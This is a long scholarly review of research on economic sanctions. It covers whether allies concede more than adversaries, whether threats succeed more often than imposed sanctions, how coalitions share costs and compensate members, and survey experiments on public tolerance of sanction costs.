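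Drezner tested his theory on the older dataset in *The Sanctions Paradox* and found that allies conceded more than adversaries, but later research has not consistently confirmed this. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) lists one later study that supported his finding, one that found no difference, and two that found American sanctions less likely to succeed against allies.

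Such disagreements can arise because each researcher controls for different things. A relationship between alliance and success may appear when the analysis includes trade, for example, and vanish when it also includes democracy. To address this, Bapat and colleagues used an earlier version of TIES to test every possible combination of eighteen factors from previous research, which took 262,143 regressions. Each factor appeared in about half of them. If a factor matters, its effect should have the same sign in nearly all of its regressions and usually be statistically significant.

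Only two factors passed this test at every stage of a dispute. Threats and sanctions were more likely to succeed when they would hurt the target badly, and when the sender acted through an international institution. Whether the sender and target were allies or rivals had no systematic effect on the success of threats or imposed sanctions. But some combinations of factors make allies look more compliant, which could explain why individual studies reached opposite conclusions.

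This is evidence against a simple version of the second half of the paradox. But if senders demand less of adversaries, as Drezner advises, a dataset that records only success or failure could show no difference between allies and adversaries even though allies had conceded far more.

Morgan and Kobayashi found that similarity between the sender's and target's alliances made no significant difference to whether a threat succeeded, but once the sender had imposed sanctions, greater similarity was associated with less success. In their data, sanctions that followed a threat succeeded 33 percent of the time. Their estimate implies a success rate of only about 13 percent if an average target's alliances were half a point more similar to the sender's.

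Selection is at best a partial explanation for this result. If friendly targets usually give way to threats, the few that refuse must care a great deal about the dispute, and sanctions will seldom move them. Morgan and Kobayashi corrected for selection in the sender's choice to impose sanctions after a refusal, but not in the target's choice to refuse. Still, if friendly targets were giving way early, threats should have succeeded more often against them, and they did not.

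Walentek and colleagues compared disputes that ended at the threat stage with disputes in which the sender imposed sanctions. Between direct allies, the odds of success were about half as high if the sender had imposed sanctions. This difference shrank as sender and target became more distant in the network of alliances, and it disappeared a little beyond the point where they shared only a common ally. Among the disputes that ended with a threat, closer ties did not make success significantly more likely, so the study does not show that allies concede more than adversaries.

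Walentek and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. States with close diplomatic ties may understand each other's resolve better, which leaves fewer misunderstandings for sanctions to correct. They may also find it easier to make threats in private.

The best evidence that allies concede more is still Drezner's study of Russia and its fourteen neighbours in the 1990s, where the sender and the formal demands were the same across cases. Hillebrand and Bervoets found Drezner's model less accurate for the 2000s, but agree that it explained quite well what Russia demanded in the 1990s and how far each state complied. They add that a less aggressive Russia might have gained less at first but served its long-term interests better.

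### Whether threats work better than sanctions

To test whether most successes come before sanctions take effect, Drezner needed data that included threats that never led to sanctions. He used American disputes over trade barriers, workers' rights and environmental protection. In these areas, the United States follows legal procedures that produce an official threat, so researchers had already recorded the threats and their results. Drezner combined three such collections, with 195 cases in all. He counted a case as a success only if the target put its promises into practice rather than just changing its laws.

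| American demand | Success when the dispute ended with a threat | Success when the United States imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Protect workers' rights | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Protect the environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All three | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference for trade barriers alone could be. The environmental cases also suggest why some sanctions succeed after a threat has failed. Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected the cases, found that many targets gave way within days of the sanctions taking effect, once they realised that the United States had not been bluffing. Hovi and colleagues thought that imposed sanctions could work only if they corrected this kind of misjudgement.

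One objection is that a quarrel over fishing nets has little in common with one over territory. Drezner replies that most of the older security cases also involved modest demands, and that changing a country's laws under foreign pressure is a serious political concession. He also argues that even if high stakes made success rarer at both stages, successes should still be concentrated at the threat stage. This answers the objection as it applies to the test of selection, but these threats came from a powerful sender with an established procedure for carrying them out, so they were probably more credible than an improvised threat against a major power.

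TIES seems at first to contradict him, because its figures suggest that imposed sanctions work more often than threats. Morgan and Kobayashi had the necessary information on 625 threats, of which 134 (21.4 percent) won at least a partial concession before sanctions began. The senders carried out 285 of the other 491 threats, and 93 of those sanctions (32.6 percent) succeeded.

The apparent conflict comes from different ways of counting failed threats. If a threat fails and the sender then imposes sanctions, Drezner counts the dispute as a case of sanctions, so the failure does not lower the success rate of threats. Morgan and Kobayashi count the same dispute as a failed threat. Researchers can apply either method to either dataset.

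| | Drezner's American cases | TIES threats |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate among all threats | 90 of 195 (46%) | 134 of 625 (21%) |
| Success rate among disputes that ended without sanctions | 90 of 135 (67%) | 134 of 340 (39%) |
| Success rate of imposed sanctions | 25 of 60 (42%) | 93 of 285 (33%) |
| Share of all successes that came before sanctions | 90 of 115 (78%) | 134 of 227 (59%) |

When successes are counted the same way in both datasets, most came before sanctions began, and senders succeeded more often in disputes that ended with a threat than in disputes that led to sanctions. Threats in TIES succeeded less often overall, but the dataset includes many vague warnings, and Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats succeeded much more often when the sender made clear what the target had to change. They estimate that a vague threat with a 10 percent chance of success would have had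 about a 32 percent chance if the demand had been clear.

Selection can occur even when few threats succeed, because the targets that refuse can still be harder to move than the average target. In the Morgan and Miers game, suppose that 47 percent of targets are yielding and that 55 percent of those hold out in the hope that the sender is bluffing. Then 21 percent of threats and 33 percent of the sanctions that follow succeed, as in TIES. If the sender had instead sanctioned every target without a threat, 47 percent would have complied. Selection therefore lowers the success rate of sanctions from 47 to 33 percent, which is still higher than the rate for threats.

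This shows only that the figures are compatible with the game. Almost any pair of success rates would fit some choice of those two percentages, and another theory might fit the figures equally well. To test whether targets and senders behave as the game predicts, researchers have to check whether success changes with each side's costs and stakes.

If negotiated settlements count as successes, threats no longer account for most of the successes in TIES: 262 of 576, or 45 percent, came at the threat stage. But the 576 include sanctions imposed without any recorded threat, which had no chance to succeed earlier. By this definition, 46 percent of the disputes that ended without sanctions succeeded, compared with 37 percent of those in which the sender imposed them. This gap is in the same direction as in Drezner's cases, but smaller.

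### Whether the sender's costs matter

In the game, a threat is less likely to succeed when carrying it out would cost the sender more. Morgan and Kobayashi tested this prediction and five others. The TIES coders had rated the expected economic cost of sanctions as minor, major or severe, and Morgan and Kobayashi treated major and severe as high. Nobody had recorded how much each government cared about a dispute, so they inferred this from its subject, assuming, for example, that territory mattered more than trade.

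| Prediction | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Threats succeed less often if sanctions would cost the sender more | Supported (−0.69) | Right direction, not significant (−0.61) |
| Threats succeed more often if the issue matters to the sender | Opposite (−0.49) | Opposite (−0.58) |
| Senders impose sanctions less often if these would cost the target more | Opposite, but weak (0.29) | Opposite (0.52) |
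| Senders impose sanctions more often if the issue matters to the target | Not significant (0.11) | Not significant (−0.03) |
| Imposed sanctions succeed more often if they cost the sender more | Not significant (0.13) | Not significant (−0.48) |
| Imposed sanctions succeed less often if the issue matters to the sender | Not significant (0.23) | Not significant (−0.55) |

A negative number means the outcome becomes less likely. The −0.69 in the first row is a large effect. It means that, on issues not classed as important to the sender, low-cost threats succeeded about 24 percent of the time and costly ones about 8 percent.

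This effect is no longer statistically significant with controls for trade, alliances, democracy and the clarity of the demand. The estimate hardly changes, from −0.69 to −0.61, but it becomes less certain, partly because missing data reduce the number of threats from 625 to 434. The smaller sample is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect twice as large as the estimate, so it would be wrong to conclude that the sender's costs do not matter.

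Morgan and Kobayashi draw the much broader conclusion that senders and targets pay little attention to each other's costs and stakes, at least in the way that bargaining models assume, and that researchers need a different theory of what happens after a threat. They base this on all six predictions in the table and on several further checks, such as leaving out trade disputes and counting settlements as successes.

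The evidence counts against the game, but some of the tests are weaker than they look. The three kinds of issue classed as important to the sender, which are military action, territory and the supply of weapons, are also classed as important to the target. A threat over territory may fail because the target cares about territory, as any bargaining model would predict. The second row of the table therefore cannot show that targets ignore the sender's resolve.

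The third row is a more serious problem for the game, because senders followed through more often when sanctions would hurt the target more. This may be because governments choose severe measures when they are already determined to act, whereas the game treats the measure as given. If so, a target could learn something about the sender's resolve from the severity of the threat, a possibility Morgan and Miers left out.

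The greatest weakness is the small number of costly threats. Walentek and colleagues report the average and spread of expected sender costs in TIES, which imply that coders expected a major cost to the sender in 45 of the 875 cases with a judgement and a severe cost in only two. They expected a major or severe cost to the target about four times as often. If costly threats were as common among Morgan and Kobayashi's 625, there were about 34 of them. The drop in success from 24 to 8 percent would then mean that about three of these threats succeeded instead of eight, so a few different coding judgements could have changed the result.

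Other statistical work is no more conclusive. Across Bapat and colleagues' many regressions, the estimated effect of the sender's costs was positive about as often as negative. Earlier studies of the older collection also found effects in both directions. Researchers who work from individual cases are more confident. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, reviews episodes from Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and lists the sender's ability to bear its own costs as one of three conditions for success.

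Governments may also avoid making costly threats, which would make the effect of cost hard to detect. If only unusually determined senders make such threats, their determination could offset the high cost, and costly threats would appear to succeed as often as less costly ones. A less determined sender making the same threats would succeed less often than the senders in the data.

Some evidence suggests that senders hold back in this way. Schneider and colleagues found that countries that bought more American exports were less likely to be under American sanctions, and they estimated that doubling those exports lowered the odds by about 40 percent. They attribute this to lobbying against sanctions by companies that would lose business.

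However, sanctions reduce exports. A country that has been under sanctions for ten years buys less from the United States because of them, and the researchers counted each of those years separately. When they looked only at the year sanctions began, countries that bought more American goods were more likely to face them. The main result may therefore reflect the effects of sanctions more than how the United States chooses its targets.

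Schneider and colleagues also estimated which countries escaped sanctions that others would have faced for similar conduct. They predicted sanctions using only violations such as coups, repression and nuclear programmes, then compared the predictions with the sanctions actually imposed. They concluded that the EU had repeatedly been too lenient with Russia, and the United States with China, which fits the idea that major powers are too expensive to punish. But the same method implies that the EU should have sanctioned Bulgaria in 24 of the 27 years, more often than Russia, although Bulgaria joined the EU in 2007. The method seems to misclassify some countries as serious offenders, so its results for Russia and China are suggestive at best.

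### Threats missing from the data

Some threats remain secret. Drezner explains that a threat over security may end before officials have written much down, and that their records are often classified. The target does not want anyone to know it gave way, and the sender may want to hide a retreat or avoid embarrassing an ally. Drezner found 39 cases in which Russia used or threatened sanctions in the 1990s, with a success rate of 59 percent. The institute that maintains the older collection had found five, with a success rate of 40 percent. If those five were among his 39, the institute had missed 34 cases, about 21 of them successes.

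Secrecy probably also distorts the comparison between allies and adversaries, because a government has more reason to hide a threat against an ally, as in the South Korean case. The datasets may therefore miss many concessions by allies while recording their public refusals, which would make allies look less willing to concede than they are.

TIES also leaves out most successful deterrence. American law threatens sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear device or sponsors terrorism, which in principle is a standing threat against every state. Morgan and colleagues start a case only when a country breaks such a law, because counting every country that complied would make threats look far more effective than they are. This is reasonable, since most countries never meant to test a bomb. But if a law did stop one of them, as Miller argues that American nonproliferation laws did, TIES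 does not record that success. Its success rates mostly measure how often governments change what they are already doing, so they are weak evidence of how well contingent sanctions keep governments from starting.

Counting each target separately can give a single policy a lot of weight. Between 2000 and 2005 the United States threatened members of the International Criminal Court to make them sign agreements exempting Americans from prosecution. This campaign accounts for 71 cases, more than a third of the non-trade disputes in those years. The researchers hired assistants who could read other languages, but their sources still favour disputes reported in the English-language press. The United States is the main sender in 48 percent of the cases, so the results describe American threats better than anyone else's.

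The coders had to estimate how much sanctions were expected to cost before they took effect, mostly from newspaper articles and history books. A historian who knows that a threat failed may describe it as weak or unrealistic, which may change the cost the coder records. TIES also ends in 2005. The researchers had planned to continue to 2010 but found that information on recent disputes was too incomplete and too many disputes were unresolved.

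Large economies were often targets in the data. The United States was the target in 103 cases, more than any other country, and Japan, China and the EU were also among the five most frequent targets. But few of the threats would have done serious economic harm to the sender. China was the target in about 45 cases, all before 2006, when its economy was less than a fifth the size of the American one. A sender therefore had much less to lose by threatening China than it would today.

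## Sharing the costs of sanctions among the states that impose them

No single state could cut China off from most of its trade, so a serious threat against it would need a coalition. The models described so far treat the sender as one government. A coalition has to convince the target that several governments will all carry out the threat, although each would lose a different amount and would prefer the others to bear the costs.

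### Why coalitions are hard to hold together

Suppose five states threaten sanctions to win a concession worth 10 to each of them. Each state that takes part loses 4 and raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. If all five take part, the chance of success is 75 percent, and each loses 4 for an expected gain of 7.5. But a state that stays out saves 4 and gives up only 1.5 of expected gain. Each state would therefore like the other four to act without it, which economists call *free-riding*. If all five reason this way, nobody imposes sanctions, and the target can ignore the threat.

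Uneven costs cause a different problem. Suppose taking part costs four of the states 1 each and the fifth 12. The four will now join willingly, but the fifth would rather have no sanctions, since it would gain 7.5 and lose 12. If the coalition needs the fifth state's consent, that state can block the threat. The other four could solve this by paying it a total of 5, split equally, which would still leave each of them 5.25 better off than with no sanctions.

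The European Union has this problem because its members adopt sanctions unanimously. If each of the 27 governments independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only 76 percent of the time. The threat against Russia that Mayer and colleagues simulated needed the EU, the United States and six other countries to act together.

### Leaders and institutions

One state usually leads in organising sanctions and tries to stop the others from free-riding. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that it does this with side payments or threats, which work only if the other states believe the leader will keep its word. A leader that has adopted costly sanctions itself, or has committed itself through an international institution, would suffer more political damage if it backed out. Across the 99 cases since 1945 that she studied, costly measures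 were associated with high levels of cooperation.

The leader's costs can also reduce its influence over its partners. In 1982 the Reagan administration threatened a trade war to make its NATO allies join sanctions on the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland. American companies were already lobbying Congress to soften the sanctions, and some members introduced bills to end them. Martin takes this as a sign that Congress would not also have supported a trade war with the allies.

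Her correlation has other possible explanations. A leading state may accept high costs mainly in disputes that its partners also care about, in which case they might have joined anyway. Her data cover only sanctions that took effect, so they leave out coalitions that never formed because no state would lead. She warns that her estimates are too imprecise to predict how many countries will join.

A larger coalition is not necessarily more effective. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tried to explain why earlier studies had found that cooperation among senders made no difference to success or even reduced it. The finding was surprising because large coalitions had far more leverage. Senders acting alone accounted for 18 percent of the target's trade on average, while the ten coalitions with significant cooperation accounted for 56 percent.

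He concluded that the main problem was enforcement. Governments that joined informal coalitions tended to backslide, which gave the target a reason to wait. Coalitions backed by an international organisation lasted longer and won more. He argued that the organisation reassures members about each other's intentions, helps governments resist domestic pressure and provides side payments. Without such support, he found, senders did worse together than alone, and "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one". Some of the difference between coalitions with and without this support may arise because organisations back sanctions their members already agree on.

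### What partners add and what they lose

In *Brothers in Arms*, Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023) estimated what each sanctioning country contributed to the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and on Russia in 2014. They measured how far trade fell between the sanctioning countries and the target, including the effect of Russia's retaliatory ban on food imports. They then put these changes into a model of world trade with 65 sectors and 141 countries or regions, and varied which countries imposed sanctions. The losses below are percentages of each country's real income.

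| | Iran, 2012 | Russia, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries imposing sanctions | 36 | 37 |
| Target's loss | 1.9% | 1.44% |
| Target's loss if every country had joined | 4.88% | 2.49% |
| Damage the average member does to the target alone | 0.049% | 0.036% |
| Damage it adds as the last to join | 0.058% | 0.040% |
| Average member's own loss if it acts alone | 0.020% | 0.125% |
| Average member's own loss if all act together | 0.023% | 0.120% |

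A coalition member's sanctions do 20 percent more damage to Iran, and 12 percent more to Russia, when other members are already taking part, because the target has fewer places to redirect its trade. But the average member adds only about 3 percent of the total damage. Its departure would barely help the target, so it can easily convince itself that leaving does no harm. Large members add much more, with the EU as a bloc accounting for 78 percent of the damage to Russia and 44 percent to Iran.

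Acting together lowered the average member's losses from sanctioning Russia but raised its losses from sanctioning Iran by about 15 percent. The sanctions on Russia mostly affected farm products and manufactured goods, which coalition members also made, so their producers gained some of the business. The embargo on Iran covered oil, which most members could not produce, so they had to compete for the same replacement supplies, which pushed up the price. Norway, an oil exporter, gained overall.

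The losses were very uneven. Greece, South Korea and Turkey lost the most relative to their size from the sanctions on Iran, and Lithuania, Estonia and Ukraine from those on Russia. Chowdhry and colleagues calculated the transfers that would leave every member with the same percentage loss. These came to $2.9 billion for the Iran sanctions and $4.9 billion for the Russia sanctions, though the second figure has a standard error of $1.8 billion. The United States would have paid more than half in both cases. Lithuania would have received 0.65 percent of its GDP and Greece 0.15 percent. Since the model measures losses against a year's income, the coalition would presumably have to raise similar sums every year.

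The members with the largest losses are not always the ones most likely to leave the coalition. The Baltic states, for example, have been among the strongest supporters of sanctions on Russia because they feel more threatened by it than most of Europe does. Compensating members so that all bear the same percentage loss would be fair in one sense, but some of the money would go to governments that would have stayed without it.

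The simulations also suggest that a coalition's membership matters more than its size. Ten well-chosen countries could have done as much damage to Iran as the 36 that actually imposed sanctions, but only if they included Russia and China. China's participation would have raised Iran's loss by about 75 percent and cost China only 0.03 percent of its income. China's political interests are therefore a much likelier explanation for its absence than a lack of compensation for lost trade.

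### Higher prices without a clear loss of output

The sanctions of 2022 went much further than those of 2014. In *Do Sanctions Backfire?*, Rios, Barba and Gianmoena (2026) estimated what happened to prices and output in 42 countries, excluding Ukraine, that sanctioned Russia. Using data up to 2013, they measured how each country's prices and GDP per person normally moved with the average of 84 countries that never imposed sanctions. They then projected these relationships forward to estimate what would have happened if each country had stayed outside the coalition.

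Relative to this projection, consumer prices were about 7.5 percent higher in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021. The increase appeared in 41 of the 42 countries and was largest in central and eastern Europe. The same method produced a result this extreme only about 2 percent of the time when applied to randomly chosen groups of countries that had not imposed sanctions. Because prices had been below the projection before 2022, they were only about 2 percent above it in 2022–2024.

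The researchers found no robust loss in GDP per person in the sanctioning countries. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 2.5 percent, but estimates based on other reference years range from roughly zero to 5 percent. They do not interpret the gain as a benefit of sanctions, because annual growth relative to the projection was 3.9 percentage points lower than in the reference years. The sanctioning countries' output was already above its projected level by 2022 and then grew more slowly.

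These figures reflect everything that affected coalition members after the invasion, including Russia's gas cuts and the nearby war. The gas cuts count as a sender cost if they were a response to the sanctions. But some of the price increase would have happened without sanctions, so 7.5 percent probably overstates their effect on prices.

A compensation fund that paid only for lost GDP might have paid nothing while households everywhere faced higher prices. Rios and colleagues also found that the burden was partly predictable. Sanctioning countries that had imported more Russian fossil fuel relative to GDP before the war had larger price increases and slower growth afterwards. Imports one standard deviation higher were associated with prices about 2.2 percent higher and annual growth almost one percentage point lower.

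### Coalitions weaker than their target

A coalition against a major power may have a smaller economy than its target. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens found that the senders had a smaller combined GDP than the target in 21 percent of the sanctions he examined from the TIES dataset. He studied how often targets responded with countersanctions, which he defined as any sanctions by the target against a sender within 365 days.

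| Sender's economy | Chance of countersanctions without an international organisation's support | With its support |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 times the target's | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Less than a third of the target's | 12.2% | 1.7% |

Mertens gives two reasons why an organisation's support might deter retaliation. It shows the target that more members could join if the dispute escalates, and it makes the sanctions look legitimate, so retaliation damages the target's reputation more.

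One of his examples is a dispute over American rules on labelling the origin of meat. In 2015 the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion of trade sanctions on the United States. Congress repealed the rules within weeks, before the sanctions took effect. He notes that the United States did not retaliate, although its economy was almost seven times as large as Canada's and Mexico's combined. However, it had no sanctions to retaliate against. The episode is better evidence that a weaker coalition can make a credible threat when an institution has authorised the penalty in advance.

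Organisations may avoid supporting sanctions when they expect retaliation, which could partly explain the statistical result. Mertens tried to correct for this by modelling how senders obtain support, and by comparing the same pairs of states before and after sanctions began. The protection for weak senders remained in both tests, but in the second the average effect of an organisation's support was no longer statistically significant. His main sample also included only 73 instances of countersanctions. Because the TIES data end in 2005, the low rate of 1.7 percent may not apply to a dispute with China today.

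### How compensation has worked

Under Article 50 of the United Nations Charter, states that suffer "special economic problems" because of Security Council measures have a right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to money. After the Council imposed its embargo on Iraq in August 1990, 21 states invoked the article. The Council could do little more than appeal to other governments and international lenders to help them. Countries were still asking the UN for a mechanism for sharing the burden in 1998.

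In September 1990 the United States organised a group of donors to help the states hit hardest by the sanctions on Iraq. The group pledged roughly $16 billion, most of it for Egypt, Turkey and Jordan. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were the largest donors, and Japan, Germany and the European Community also contributed. The United States also cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt.

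It is hard to say how much cooperation the aid secured. Turkey closed the pipeline that carried much of Iraq's oil to the Mediterranean in August, before the donors had organised, so their aid can at most have helped keep it closed. Egypt sent troops to the coalition, so some of its aid was a reward for joining a war. Jordan relied on Iraq for most of its oil and kept importing it, which the Council's sanctions committee tolerated. Jordan stayed out of the military coalition and received far less from the Gulf states than Egypt and Turkey did.

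The emergency aid was meant for 1990 and 1991, but the embargo lasted until 2003, and a single payment did not give Turkey a lasting reason to enforce it. Turkish governments complained throughout the 1990s that their losses had far exceeded the aid, and they allowed lorry drivers to bring in Iraqi fuel in breach of the embargo.

The EU used exemptions instead when it banned Russian oil in 2022. The European Commission proposed the ban in early May, but Hungary refused. Hungary is landlocked, its main refinery ran largely on Russian crude from a pipeline, and it wanted money to convert the refinery. At the end of the month, EU leaders agreed to ban oil that arrived by sea and temporarily exempt pipeline oil, mainly for the benefit of Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia. Bulgaria could keep importing Russian crude by sea until the end of 2024.

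The other members secured this unanimous agreement without any government paying another, by accepting a weaker embargo and letting exempt refineries buy discounted Russian crude that their competitors could not. Together with promises by Germany and Poland to stop using the pipeline, the ban covered about 90 percent of the EU's oil imports from Russia. Czechia stopped importing Russian crude in 2025, but Hungary and Slovakia were still importing it three years after the agreement.

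Exempting a state can be better for the group than paying it to join. In the earlier example, the fifth state would lose 12 by taking part, while its participation is worth only 7.5 to the coalition, or 1.5 to each of the five states. But an exempt state gains 6 at no cost, so once it expects an exemption, it will no longer join for a payment of 5 and would need at least 10.5. Other members may then claim that they need exemptions too.

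### A fund agreed in advance

A compensation fund redistributes the coalition's costs without reducing the total. It can make a threat credible only if the sanctions would bring a net gain to the coalition as a whole but not to a member whose consent it needs. In the example with uneven costs, a target that knows the fifth state would lose from the sanctions will expect that state to block them. If the target can see beforehand that the fifth state will receive 5 in compensation, it has to take the threat seriously. If the fifth state's cost were 40 instead of 12, the five states' combined losses would exceed their combined gains, and no way of dividing the costs would help.

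Agreeing on the terms early would also weaken the bargaining position of exposed members. Hungary could ask for a lot in May 2022 because the other members wanted a quick decision. The 1990 arrangement came together within weeks largely because rich Gulf states felt directly threatened by Iraq. A future coalition might not include such donors.

The donors' promises also lack credibility, because after a violation the donors would be suffering losses from the sanctions and could refuse to pay, just as a sender can refuse to impose sanctions. Depositing the money in advance would largely solve this problem. If the fund returned the deposits when no violation occurred, a successful threat would cost the donors little more than the temporary use of their money. The fund should also not depend on one country. Under the transfers that Chowdhry and colleagues calculated, the coalition would have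 lost more than half of the money if the United States had withdrawn.

Deciding how much each member should receive would be difficult, because governments have an incentive to exaggerate their losses and even careful estimates are uncertain. Payments based on past imports from the target would be harder to manipulate, and the findings on Russian energy suggest that these imports predict which members lose most. But payments based on current imports would reward members for staying dependent on the target. The coalition could avoid this by using imports from before the agreement and reducing the payments each year, which would give members a reason to find other suppliers.

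The target can also try to exhaust the fund by aiming countersanctions at the members with the largest claims. If sanctions against a major power cost the EU 1 percent of its GDP, that loss alone would be almost $200 billion a year, compared with transfers of $4.9 billion for the limited sanctions of 2014. The fund would need to cover only the part of the loss that made essential members unwilling to continue, but even that could be many times larger than anything governments have paid so far. Payments to governments would also not help voters facing higher prices unless the governments passed the money on.

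Money also cannot replace goods that few other countries supply. When coalition members compete for the same scarce oil, as in the Iranian case, compensation payments may raise the price further. Shared stockpiles or supply contracts signed in advance would help more in such cases, because they would reduce the losses rather than compensate for them.

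## Survey experiments on whether citizens accept the costs

Compensation may keep a government in a coalition, but an elected government also answers to voters who pay more for fuel or lose their jobs. A target that expects those voters to turn against the sanctions can refuse the demand and wait. Ordinary polls are a poor guide to how voters would react to a particular cost, because disputes differ in many other ways. American polls since 1977, for example, suggest growing support for ending the embargo on Cuba. People may have decided that the embargo had failed, or younger people who did not remember the missile crisis may have been less afraid of Cuba.

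A *survey experiment* avoids this problem by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. If the versions differ only in the number of jobs lost to sanctions, any difference in support too large to be chance must be due to the job losses. In a *conjoint* experiment, researchers vary several features at once and estimate the effect of each.

### How fast support falls

Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson (2017), in *Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support*, ran what they believed was the first survey experiment on attitudes to sanctions. In January 2015 they recruited 1,738 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and each person rated three imaginary sanctions proposals on a 9-point scale. Each proposal targeted a foreign country that had either invaded a neighbour or cracked down on a minority, and the expected costs and effects of the sanctions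 varied at random.

| Change in the story | Effect on support (9-point scale) |
|---|---|
| American jobs lost rise from 100 to 10,000 | −0.9 |
| Deterring the target from a repeat goes from "not likely" to probable or certain | +1.2 |
| Progress towards stopping the present abuse goes from imperceptible to meaningful | +0.6 |
| Harm to the target's economy goes from imperceptible to severe | At most +0.5 |
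| Sanctions could also deter other countries | +0.33 |
| The target invaded a neighbour instead of repressing a minority | Close to zero |

The researchers treated 10,000 lost jobs as a moderately high loss, based on an estimate that 26 American sanctions programmes had together eliminated 200,000 to 260,000 jobs in 1995. Their analysis assumes that support falls by the same amount each time job losses rise tenfold, which works out at about 0.45 points, so going from 100 to 1,000 lost jobs reduces support as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The experiment did not establish this pattern, so it is risky to extend it to a dispute with a major power, where losses could far exceed the 55,000 jobs in the experiment's highest-loss version.

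Average ratings also don't show how many people change sides, but a simpler experiment published by E-International Relations reports percentages. In June and July 2022, 1,728 Americans each saw one of three statements. One expressed support for sanctions against Russia, and the others added "even if it means US consumers pay more" for goods or for gas. When the statement didn't mention cost, 64 percent agreed, including 73 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans. When it mentioned higher prices, only Democrats remained above 50 percent, so Republican support fell by at least 16 points. Whether the higher prices were for goods or gas made little difference. *Is there a Partisan Divide in Citizens' Preferences on Ukraine Support?*, which draws on experiments with 2,334 Americans, also found that economic costs mattered to supporters of both parties but more to Republicans.

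The political scientist Paul Musgrave used contingent valuation, a method economists developed to measure how much people would pay for something with no market price. In his American surveys, too, support for sanctions declined substantially as the expected cost rose. In a 2022 experiment, people also invoked moral arguments less often when the sanctions were more expensive. Someone may therefore sincerely call sanctions a duty and still oppose them when told what they would cost.

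In all these experiments the researchers told people what the sanctions would cost, but in real disputes voters have to guess. *Enhancing public support for international sanctions* (Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2022 that asked 1,152 Germans and 1,117 Poles how much a full embargo on Russian oil, gas and coal would reduce their country's GDP over a year. The average guess was 14.2 percent in Germany and 12.2 percent in Poland, while the estimates the researchers used were about 3 and 1 percent. Learning the lower figure raised support for the embargo by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. That effect is modest for such a large correction, and a government can use this approach only when voters overestimate what the sanctions would cost.

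The correction also changed people's stated views more than their behavior. Participants could do a tedious number-spotting task to earn small donations for a group campaigning against Russian energy imports, and those who had learned the true estimate were no more willing to do it. However, the task measures enthusiasm for activism. A government mainly needs voters not to punish it for the sanctions, and the task provides little evidence about whether they would.

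### What can offset the cost

The prospect of success seems to increase support most. In an experiment by Heinrich and colleagues, probably or certainly preventing a repeat raised support by more than losing 10,000 jobs reduced it. They estimate that sanctions that did this but eliminated about 46,000 jobs would be as popular as sanctions that eliminated 100 jobs and probably would not prevent a repeat. This assumes that people weigh each feature separately, and they warn that deterrence may win support only when the domestic cost is low. Musgrave also found that likely success made Americans substantially more willing to pay.

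But a government cannot create this support just by announcing that its sanctions will work. McLean and Roblyer (2017), in *Public Support for Economic Sanctions*, asked American college students about sanctions on a fictional country that posed a military threat. The students' own judgement of whether the sanctions would work affected their support, and the researchers' estimate of success affected it only by changing that judgement. A public that has watched earlier sanctions fail may be hard to convince.

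McLean and Roblyer's scenario varied the harm to the target but mentioned no cost to the United States. Students were less likely to support sanctions that caused ordinary people in the target country a lot of pain, and preferred measures aimed at the leadership. In Drezner's model, hostile governments accept costly sanctions partly because they value the target's losses. Voters seem to value those losses less. Severe harm to the target's economy raised support only a little in the experiment by Heinrich and colleagues, and telling Germans and Poles what Russia would lose added nothing to the effect of telling them their own country's cost. This is a problem for the sender, because measures that spare the population may also be easier for the target to endure.

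It is less clear whether a security motive makes people accept higher costs. Heinrich and colleagues found almost no difference between responses to an invasion and to a crackdown, even though respondents read that the invader would probably attack at least two more countries. But the researchers deliberately avoided suggesting any direct threat to the United States, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond when they feel in danger themselves.

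Europeans who live near Russia provide a better test. *Economic hardship weakens European support for hard power, but not humanitarian aid* (2025) uses surveys of about 75,000 people in 33 countries. People who worry about prices may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the researchers needed changes in worry that were unrelated to opinions about Ukraine. They used the combination of local cold weather in the week before each interview and the country's energy inflation, which affects how much people think about heating bills. A one-point rise in economic concern, a large change, lowered support for sanctions by 0.43 points on a 4-point scale.

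Economic concern lowered support for sanctions, military aid and financial aid, taken together, by 1.54 points in countries where people saw little threat from Russia, but by only 0.16 points where they saw a serious one. This fits the idea that fear makes people more willing to accept economic costs. But the 1.54-point estimate is very imprecise, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

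Musgrave's results are less encouraging for threats against China. In an experiment about a crisis over Taiwan, Americans would not accept any economic cost to themselves to sanction China. People might feel differently after watching a real invasion. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, 69 percent of Americans in a PBS, NPR and Marist College poll said they would accept higher energy prices as a result of sanctions. But a threat can deter an invasion only if the target believes it beforehand, when the public appears more reluctant to bear the costs.

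Sharing the burden seems to increase support. Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko (2023), in *Enhancing Public Support for International Sanctions*, an earlier and longer version of their study, included a conjoint experiment in Germany and Poland. Respondents preferred sanctions with a larger coalition, lower domestic costs and higher costs for the target. They were also more supportive if the government offered aid to offset the losses or developed sustainable energy to replace Russian oil.

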